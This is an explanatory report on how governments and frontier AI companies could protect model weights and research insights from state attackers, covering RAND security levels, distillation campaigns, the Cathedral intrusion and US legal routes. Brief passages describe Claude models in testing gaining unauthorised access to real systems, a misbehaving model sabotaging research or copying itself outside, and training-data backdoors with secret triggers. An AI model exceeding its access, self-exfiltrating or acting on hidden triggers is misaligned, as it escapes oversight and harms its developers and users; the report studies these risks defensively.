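# Government support for protecting AI technology against state adversaries: what it could require and how long preparation might take

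## What is to be protected, from whom, and how security is graded

A handful of private companies, most of them American, develop the most capable AI models. Other states have good reason to want these frontier AI companies' technology, since a country that copies a leading model, or learns how to build one, saves years of work and a great deal of money. Companies know how to defend themselves against criminals and competitors, but the intelligence service of a major power is harder to defend against. It can recruit an employee, tamper with a shipment of computers or work on a single target for years, and a company has no intelligence service of its own to counter it. This has led to a debate, mostly American so far, over what a government would have to supply or require to protect these companies, and how early it would have to start.

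### What an attacker could take

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which take up terabytes in the largest models. Setting these numbers through training is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For running a finished model, it gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The study suggests that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot recall the copy.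 The defender's only natural advantage is that terabytes take time to move out of a network, so a security team can watch for the transfer or slow it down.

Research insights, the methods and design know-how behind advanced models, are far less bulky than model weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so there is no single file to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival that steals a method can use it in every model it builds afterwards, provided it has the chips and staff to do so, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated.

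The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes two further assets, a model's input data and its outputs. Much training data comes from the public web or commercial vendors, so a company often never had exclusive control of it. The greater worry with inputs is that an enemy plants something in them. Outputs matter because they can be used to train another model.

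That last technique is called distillation. The copier sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, where possible with the written reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce the same. The copier can do this through a paid account, without breaking in. The result is an imitation, and the copier needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. But securing the weights does not prevent distillation while the company sells access to the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April 2026 that foreign actors could use such campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that the copying can strip out guardrails the original developer had put in.

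### Grading attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 study also supplied the vocabulary that later plans use. It drew on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways someone could get at model weights. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others require far greater means, such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions or, at the extreme, taking over the site by military force. Some of the tools are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an outsider full remote control of a device. The vast majority of the 38 methods had already been used in real attacks.

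*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Experts were asked how feasible each attack route was for each grade against an average technology company. They judged eight routes likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. Five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these grades. In principle, a countermeasure belongs to the lowest level whose corresponding attacker could use the route it blocks, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

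For each level, the table gives the attacker and one example built from measures on RAND's lists. The team sizes and budgets for OC1 and OC3 come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses the same scale. Those for OC2 come from RAND's definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. The OC5 figures come from Thiergart and colleagues.

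| Level | Attacker | Size of the effort | Example of what the level stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist tries leaked passwords on thousands of companies at once. A second login step blocks the attempt. |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker lures an employee into typing a password on a fake page. Without the employee's physical security key, the password does not open sensitive systems. |
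| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | A disgruntled employee tries to copy the weights. The software lets staff use the model but gives them no way to copy it out. |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services (OC4) | Operations that the top services can run more than 100 times a year | An intelligence service takes over a server through a flaw that nobody else knows. Hardware caps the speed at which data can leave. |
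| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | About 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion | A state team tries to read secrets from a machine's emissions. Full isolation, guarded space and deliberate noise hide the signal. |

RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker or most of that attacker's operations, but that a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. It also asks for more redundancy against stronger attackers, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a state will have ways through some of them. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder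 a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and RAND offers them as a starting point for security teams rather than as a standard to certify against. In 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable for the time being and expected that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is drafting a technical standard for the top level with engineers from AI companies and government specialists. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes an opponent comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known, who spend years and up to $1 billion, and who can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. This opponent has a hundred times as many people and a thousand times as much money as the crime syndicate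 at OC3.

RAND's study cites Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, as implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, so an operation using 1,000 would occupy well under one per cent of them. A budget figure may understate the danger, because states develop break-in tools once and reuse them, so each further operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. However, even the most capable states rarely mount operations of this size, and a government would have to rank an AI company among its handful of top targets. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models could speed up the development of their own successors. They expect states to have strong incentives to acquire that capability or to stop a rival from having it.

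### Sabotage and tampering

An attacker can stop a rival without stealing anything. It could alter the weights, which can degrade a model's performance or open the way to targeted attacks, according to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*. It could also poison the training data, for instance to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger and then does what the attacker wants. Or it could make the computers fail. Security specialists class these as attacks on integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) or availability (the system works when its owner needs it), while theft is an attack on confidentiality.

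RAND built its levels around theft alone and left data poisoning out of the 38 routes, whereas Thiergart and colleagues set out to protect all three. This difference affects which defences are needed. A cap on outgoing traffic can hold back stolen weights even after every other defence has failed, but it does not stop a poisoned dataset from coming in. The draft requires screening for poisoned data, but acknowledges that the best available screening does not suffice against a sophisticated opponent. Which building rules a company needs also depends on whether it fears sabotage as well as the theft of weights and encryption keys.

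They also count a misbehaving AI model as an insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the building. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, though the first draft contains none designed specifically for it.

### Terms from government secrecy

RAND's benchmark for SL5 is protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence, and the SL5 draft draws partly on the same rules. Four terms come from these rules.

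A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The government first looks into the person's background, conduct and foreign ties. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Even with a clearance, a person needs a job-related reason to see any particular piece of classified information.

A compartment restricts a body of information or work to named people who need it, whatever clearance others hold. US agencies protect their most sensitive intelligence this way and call it Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI).

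People handle that material in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which may be one room or a whole building. A US intelligence directive, ICD 705, sets the rules for building one, including its walls, alarms, entrances, soundproofing and measures against leaking emissions.

Accreditation is an authority's formal approval of a facility or computer system for protected work. Nobody may use a room for classified material until the responsible official has checked the finished room against the standard and approved it. An AI company's weights are not ordinarily classified, so the SL5 draft substitutes company equivalents, with the company's security chief as the accrediting authority.

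### Evidence that states target AI companies

The firmest evidence is the case of Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Ding stole over 2,000 pages of confidential material about AI while secretly setting up a company in China, as Feith recounts in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. Under US law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, so prosecutors do not have to show that a government ordered it. Ding was an insider with legitimate access, which puts the case at RAND's third grade of attacker, far below the fifth.

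The public record includes fewer cases involving weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody leaked one of the most capable models of its day. One was a Meta language model, leaked in 2023, and the other was a model by the French company Mistral, whose leak was confirmed in January 2024. Both are known as leaks, not as operations by a foreign state.

There is far more evidence of distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that Chinese firms had distilled their models on a large scale, and Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The White House issued a memo in April about campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

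The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory published in September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, and switched automatically to another pathway when a company blocked one. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these firms used it to extract restricted capabilities,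 in breach of the American companies' terms.

The claim that Chinese firms distilled American models on a large scale seems well supported, since several companies that can see their own traffic reported it separately, though all of them compete with the firms they accuse. The Chinese state's role is much less certain. The agencies wrote that the campaigns "likely" took place with the government's awareness, which falls short of saying that the government directed them. They also called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' model development, but they inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. A campaign's size reflects the firms' effort and doesn't establish how much of the finished models' ability came from the copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came to a similar view in November, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities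 extracted from American models, and added that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

The advisory's list of source models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But the agencies date the distillation behind those models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and R1 itself to early 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 after GPT-5's release, so the list may combine sources for several versions, though the agencies do not explain the discrepancy.

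Testimony to Congress gives experienced people's views but few facts that an outsider could check. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from it after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that private companies are now among the main targets. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which reported the hearing, mentions no specific theft from an AI company. It also says that the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI but, unlike with quantum technology,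 had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it.

On 8 December 2026, the NSA made the most direct official statement about the threat, saying that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement as quoted includes no cases, countries or dates. The NSA was also responding to reports that it was slowing the industry down, so it had a reason to stress the threat and its own usefulness. But the agency monitors foreign intelligence services, and it presumably knows more than it published.

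No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how often such attacks happen or how many succeed.

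## Deciding what needs the government and what companies can do alone

A frontier AI company can buy most of what it needs to keep criminals out. To keep out a foreign intelligence service, it also needs some things that nobody sells and others that it may have too little reason to buy. How much a government should do depends on how well companies already protect themselves and why they haven't done more.

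### How secure the companies are now

Several companies publish policies that tie their security to what their models can do. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, describes two of these policies as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which is too low to stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee, for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI, in Nevo's reading, did not commit to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

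Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is more detailed. It lists what the company plans to do itself alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two lists diverge as models become more dangerous. For models that can stand in for the rare specialists who could design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry, but promises only to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now. It also recommends SL4 for models that can do the work of a company's whole research staff, with controls that bind even the chief executive. Its own plans for that stage include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, but no specific security level.

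Even the recommendation for the industry is one level below the highest, although Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft for companies at this stage.

Outside judgements of the security level that companies have reached are rough. Nevo, offering a well-informed opinion rather than a measurement, wrote that if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. The companies are also hard to rank against each other. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues based partly on interviews with officials and AI companies, found that their policies draw on different standards. Some use a federal catalogue of security controls, some use an audit scheme from the accounting profession and some use RAND's own levels, while other developers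 disclose much less.

Publicly known break-ins provide a different kind of evidence. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to combine two critical flaws and take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that this took them less than 72 hours. They also got into OpenAI's repository on GitHub, where companies store code, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026).

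### The Cathedral intrusion

The best-documented case came in October 2026, when a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal business systems. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had founded the firm months earlier, and it sells AI security tools to companies and federal agencies. The Washington Post first reported this, based on a draft of Cathedral's report. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Post's coverage on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives many of the details.

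Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws and report them. According to Anthropic, the researchers first spent several days attacking the company's own software and failed. They then turned to commercial software that Anthropic and other firms use for administration and sales, and Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic said the systems also held business contacts of some customers and partners, and basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights, and Cathedral's reported findings include none of these.

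So the intrusion did not reach the asset that RAND's security levels are meant to protect. But staff also share research insights in messages, and a spy with the same access might have learned something useful from the Slack conversations. Nobody has published what those conversations contained.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells the remedy and Anthropic has customers to reassure. The Post also showed the report to Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, who thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk everywhere,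 and that Anthropic could have handled these applications better.

An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind, as Tangermann reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). This seems right for the business systems. A few days' work by a small firm is closer to RAND's second or third grade of attacker than to its fifth, and a state service could presumably do the same. The inference doesn't extend to the weights, which Cathedral never reached. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. That is mildly reassuring, although researchers in a bounty programme have less reason to hide than a spy does.

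The weak point was an outside supplier, and this was not the only such case in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, tested without their usual safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because somebody had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. Yet Anthropic's list of basic precautions for the industry includes central control of third-party applications, which requires no government help.

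### Why companies may spend too little

Nevo gives two reasons why companies left to themselves will spend less on security than society would want. One is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. The other is that a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not.

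To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a measure costs a company $1 billion, mostly in delay, and lowers the chance that a state steals its model by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the measure is worth only $500 million to it, so it declines. If a theft would cost the country $50 billion, the measure is worth $5 billion to the country, so the country would be better off if the company adopted it. Now suppose that $700 million of the measure's cost comes from falling behind competitors. If every competitor had to adopt the same measure, the cost would fall to $300 million, and the company would gain from the measure even counting only its own losses.

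Companies have strong motives to protect their technology themselves. Their models and methods are most of what they own, and customers may leave a supplier that cannot keep secrets. Leading developers also have the money and the engineers, and Mitch and colleagues treat this as a serious argument against government intervention. The motive is strongest where a thief would become a competitor and where the defence is cheap and does not slow work down. It is much weaker for SL5. A state that takes the weights for its own military may never compete with the company for customers. A full defence against such a state also slows research every day, while the theft may never happen or never come to light.

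Anthropic's record suggests that the competition problem is real. Its first policy, in 2023, consisted of what it calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company would pause development if it could not have them ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with two lists, one for itself and one of recommendations for the industry. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

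This is also a convenient belief for a company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company should try very hard to do at least what it says everybody should have to do. If the industry-wide list describes what safety requires, then by Anthropic's own account, doing less is not enough. The objection is fair, but it does not refute the argument about incentives, because a company that says its competitors are holding it back is giving a reason for a rule that binds them all.

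The Cathedral case fits the theory less well. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to protect salary data and customer contacts, but its business systems still had a security gap. Some gaps exist because a fast-growing company with many suppliers is hard to secure, and a law that only demanded better security would not close them.

### What only a state has

Companies cannot buy some of what SL5 requires, and the clearest example is classified threat intelligence. An agency learns what a foreign service is planning by intercepting its communications, breaking into its computers or recruiting its staff. A private company that tried this would be committing crimes in several countries. It also cannot buy the results from an agency, which shares them only with people who have clearances because it can lose its source if they leak. Nevo therefore wants the intelligence agencies to set up a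 dedicated effort to collect and share warnings about threats to AI systems, with faster clearances for key people in the industry.

The same agencies keep files on individuals. A company can pay an investigator to check an applicant's criminal record, degrees and past employers, but not to find out whether the applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Any record of such a meeting would be in counterintelligence files that private investigators may not search. Agencies will not sell employers access to these files, because the contents could ruin innocent people or alert those who are guilty. Officials would have to run the check themselves and tell the company as much as the law allows.

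Hardware is less clear-cut. Anti-tamper technology makes a device hard to open or alter without the owner noticing, for instance by erasing its secret keys when somebody breaks the casing. Emission control stops the device from leaking information through stray electromagnetic signals. Commercial versions of both exist, but a foreign intelligence service can buy a commercial product and take it apart, and the government has withheld some of its own anti-tamper technology from industry because it considers the technology sensitive. The obstacle here is a policy, which the government could change. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release the relevant technology and pay to bring it into ordinary chip and server design.

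Companies can hire armed guards, who may be enough to stop burglars, but no security contractor will hold off soldiers. A state can send its own forces. It can also threaten to retaliate, which may deter an attack better than any physical barrier. Military protection is the form of government support that companies are least likely to need, because most spies would rather bribe an employee than attack a site.

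Finally, a government has legal powers. It can search premises, arrest a thief and punish foreign firms that use stolen technology. It can also change employment law, which might conflict with screening staff as thoroughly as SL5 requires. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent for an exception. Above all, a government can bind every competitor at once, which removed $700 million of the cost in the invented example. A company cannot do this however much it spends, because its rivals have no duty to accept its terms. An industry body that certifies secure companies could partly fill this role, but only for companies that choose to join.

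Testing by government specialists who imitate a state attack almost belongs on this list, because they may use flaws and techniques that no commercial tester has.

### What companies can do themselves

Companies can do much of the work without government help. Measures such as physical security keys are ordinary engineering, and even the SL4 cap on outgoing data requires no classified information. A company can also keep the weights on as few machines as possible, separate its research systems from its sales department's tools, and check each outside application before connecting it.

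Companies are in some ways better placed than the government to defend against distillation, because they can see their own traffic. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes one defence from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. When a model works through a long task, it writes visible notes between steps, which are valuable training material for a copier. Anthropic has a smaller model rewrite the notes as a shorter paraphrase before the customer sees them. It tested this by training other models on the transcripts and measuring how much they improved. Paraphrasing clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against somebody who deliberately tries to get round them.

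Companies can also collect threat intelligence, but only about their own users. In September 2026, Anthropic's threat intelligence team published a report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, including hacking, state surveillance and illicit distillation. The company banned the accounts in each case and shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). However, the company can only see activity on its own servers, so it may detect that somebody is using thousands of fake accounts without learning who ordered it.

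Other tasks are hard for a company only because they cost so much. Nevo estimates that data centres built to SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks that nobody is likely to build one without government support. The largest technology companies already spend similar sums on data centres, but they lack a commercial reason to accept the extra cost and delay. A government could provide one through a subsidy, a contract or a rule. Apart from any restricted technology, the rest of the work would be much like any large construction project.

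### The case for a light touch

Those who want the government to do little agree that AI companies should be secure, but doubt that officials would improve matters. Mitch and colleagues, who offer both strict and loose options, set out most of the case. Strict requirements cost money and slow research even at rich companies, and foreign competitors, for instance in China, may not face them. A country could then lose its lead because of rules meant to protect it. Small firms would suffer most, because needing a facility or compliance department that OpenAI can afford might keep a new company out of the market.

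They also point to the lack of precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing great harm to society, whereas regulators of nuclear plants or electricity grids know what a failure looks like. Some experts think such harm is unlikely. In 2023, Meta's then chief AI scientist called fears about dangerous AI "preposterously ridiculous".

Most of the people who understand how frontier models are built work for the companies. An official who does not know how a training run works may demand a measure that stops the research but does little to hinder spies. Mitch and colleagues see an advantage in standards written by industry, because these would better reflect how the companies operate. The lightest of their four options leaves security to the companies and offers them voluntary help, such as shared intelligence, government testing and access to official vetting programmes. They rate this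 option best for limiting the burden on industry but worst for security, because it would help only the companies that take part, and only in certain areas.

The point about small firms is fairly easy to address by exempting them. Anthropic wants any rules to spare smaller developers, and a policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) includes a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Companies below such a threshold are also less likely targets for a top-priority state operation. The expertise behind the rules depends on who drafts them, and the SL5 Task Force already brings together company engineers and government specialists.

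The worry about slower research is harder to answer, because common rules at home would not slow a rival abroad, and part of the $700 million in the example would remain. But theft also shrinks a country's lead, since a foreign rival that copies each new model benefits from the research behind it. Outsiders cannot judge whether security or spying would lose a country more time, because they do not know how often spies succeed. The light touch is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks that state theft is rare or that stolen technology soon becomes outdated. But voluntary help leaves companies' incentives unchanged, so it is a poor choice for someone who expects models to become decisive for national security within a few years.

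### Preparing now and switching on later

Nevo proposes that the government start developing the means of reaching SL5 before that disagreement is settled, without yet requiring anyone to use all of them. Nevo calls this creating optionality. Agencies would fund hardware that resists tampering, work out how to screen staff, and build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train large ones. The pilots would handle sensitive government work in the meantime. They could also house a model in an emergency, if a company discovered after training it that it was too important to leave where it was. If AI became critical to national security, the government could then require the full set of protections, pay for them, or offer them.

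The advantage of this plan is that the slow steps start early, and steps that disrupt research happen only if necessary. Designing a tamper-resistant server, for example, takes years but does not interrupt research, while moving researchers onto an isolated network does. Nevo says that preparing in this way does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems nearly right, although the preparation would take up the time of security engineers whom the companies also need for everyday defence.

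A plan of this kind can fail in two ways. First, protection that starts later can't undo earlier theft. This makes waiting riskier for research insights than for weights, which go out of date sooner. Second, the protections might never start. Someone has to decide when to start them, probably on uncertain evidence and when a delay would do the most harm. Anthropic's 2023 if-then policy was a similar plan, and the company rewrote it before it had to make the hard choice. A government would face similar pressure from companies and from its own wish to stay ahead, which is a reason to settle in advance who decides and on what evidence.

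Companies can do some tasks without such a trigger. For example, they can separate their business software from their research now, and Cathedral's experience suggests that they should. The table groups the main tasks by who can do them.

| Task | What a company can do alone | What needs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Control access to the weights | Nearly all of it, by limiting copies, staff access and outgoing data | Little |
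| Secure outside business software | All of it, with the suppliers' cooperation | Nothing |
| Resist distillation | Spot suspicious accounts, ban them and make outputs less useful to copy | Identify who is behind a campaign and penalise foreign firms |
| Learn of planned attacks | Study its own traffic and buy commercial reports | Collect and share classified intelligence |
| Screen staff | Check public records, references and conduct at work | Check counterintelligence files and change employment law where necessary |
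| Protect hardware from tampering and leaks | Buy or design commercial protections | Release restricted technology |
| Guard the site | Hire guards against ordinary intruders | Deter or repel an armed attack by a state |
| Test the defences | Hire testers and pay bounties | Imitate a state attack with secret tools |
| Build an SL5 data centre | Design, construction and operation | A reason to bear the cost, and restricted technology |
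| Hold all competitors to one standard | Certify those that volunteer | Bind the rest by law |

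## Choosing the legal route for government involvement

An agency and a company can share intelligence about a planned attack by agreement, but making a reluctant company spend billions on security takes legal power. American officials used or considered several such powers in 2026, which gives some evidence of how they work. The table compares five routes. Its speeds for partnerships and export controls are based on what happened that year, and the others are rough estimates.

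| Route | How soon it can start | What it can compel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Months | Nothing | Agencies' money and specialists |
| Conditions in government contracts | Months, when an agency signs or renews a contract | Security measures, but only from companies that want the business | Higher prices, or suppliers that walk away |
| Binding security rules | Probably a year or more, if Congress has to pass a law | Any measure in the law, from every company it covers | Companies' spending and slower research |
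| Export controls | Days | A halt to releasing technology to foreigners | Customers and foreign staff lose access |
| Government-owned facilities | Years | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires companies to use them | Construction, at public expense |

### Voluntary partnership

The broadest American offer of help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Presidents use such memoranda to instruct government agencies, and they place no duty on private companies. Most of NSPM-11 concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but two paragraphs of its fourth section cover secure computing and help for companies.

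Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The deadline was 3 October. The partnerships should help to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation, and they "may include" six kinds of help:

- sharing threat intelligence
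- joint exercises in which friendly specialists attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors already receive

This covers most of what companies cannot get elsewhere, except a common standard that binds their competitors. But the partnerships only "may" include these things, so an agency that gave one company one intelligence briefing could argue that it had complied. The memorandum also provides no money, so agencies depend on what Congress has given them.

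Section 4(b) set an earlier deadline, 3 September, for the president's science adviser and budget director to write a roadmap for giving the national security agencies enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include new high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses. These would serve the agencies, and the section doesn't provide for companies to train or store their own models there.

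Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this the agencies have delivered. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, and agencies would not normally publish a threat briefing or a plan for a secure site. The clearest public sign is the NSA's statement of 8 December that it was collaborating with AI companies against foreign spies. As quoted by Lotz and in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the statement does not name a company or specify what help the agency is giving. It could refer to the new partnerships or to earlier contacts. The NSA's AI Security Center already had a partnership programme for industry, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted it extended to frontier developers and the data centres that house their weights. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the agency help them detect and analyse threats,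 again only if they volunteer.

Partnership suits tasks that both sides want done, such as passing on a warning that a foreign service is trying to recruit an engineer. But it does not change companies' incentives, and the company with the weakest security may decline to take part.

A presidential memorandum is also easy to undo. NSPM-11 replaced one that President Biden had issued less than two years earlier, in October 2024 (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026). A data centre lasts much longer than that, and a company may hesitate to redesign its buildings or hiring around help that the next president could withdraw.

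### Conditions in government contracts

An agency can refuse to buy from a company that does not meet its security requirements. Mitch and colleagues describe how this might work for AI if the government extended its existing programme for approving cloud services for federal use to cover AI developers. A developer would write a security plan, pay an outside assessor to check it and keep reporting incidents afterwards. The requirements would have three tiers, depending on how sensitive the government's data was and how much harm a failure could do. The White House budget office could start this by issuing guidance to agencies, so Congress would not have to create a new regulator.

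Mitch and colleagues rate this route as middling for security, compliance and the burden on industry. Developers that do not sell to the government can ignore the conditions, and others may stop selling to the government if the conditions are too strict.

How well contract conditions work also depends on how much the government spends. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on quickly adopting commercial AI for military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November. Nevo estimated that data centres built to SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even if the cost were only $20 billion, a year of spending at the 2025 level would equal about one per cent of it. Military spending on AI has probably grown since then, but a company would still not build such a data centre just to keep the Pentagon as a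 customer. Contract conditions are more promising for cheap measures, or where the government pays for the extra security as part of the contract.

NSPM-11 instead uses contracts to protect the military's access to AI models. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Companies that secure their models poorly are therefore less likely to lose contracts under the clause, which is the memorandum's strongest threat.

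### Export controls

Export controls can take effect within days. On 12 June 2026, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that imposed export controls on two of its models. The department administers export controls on commercial technology, and American rules let it require a licence from a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the two models, among the country's most capable, were then unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security.

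In principle, an export control need not affect American customers, but switching the models off for everybody may have been the only safe way to comply. A company that sells access online cannot easily tell which users are foreigners, and under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

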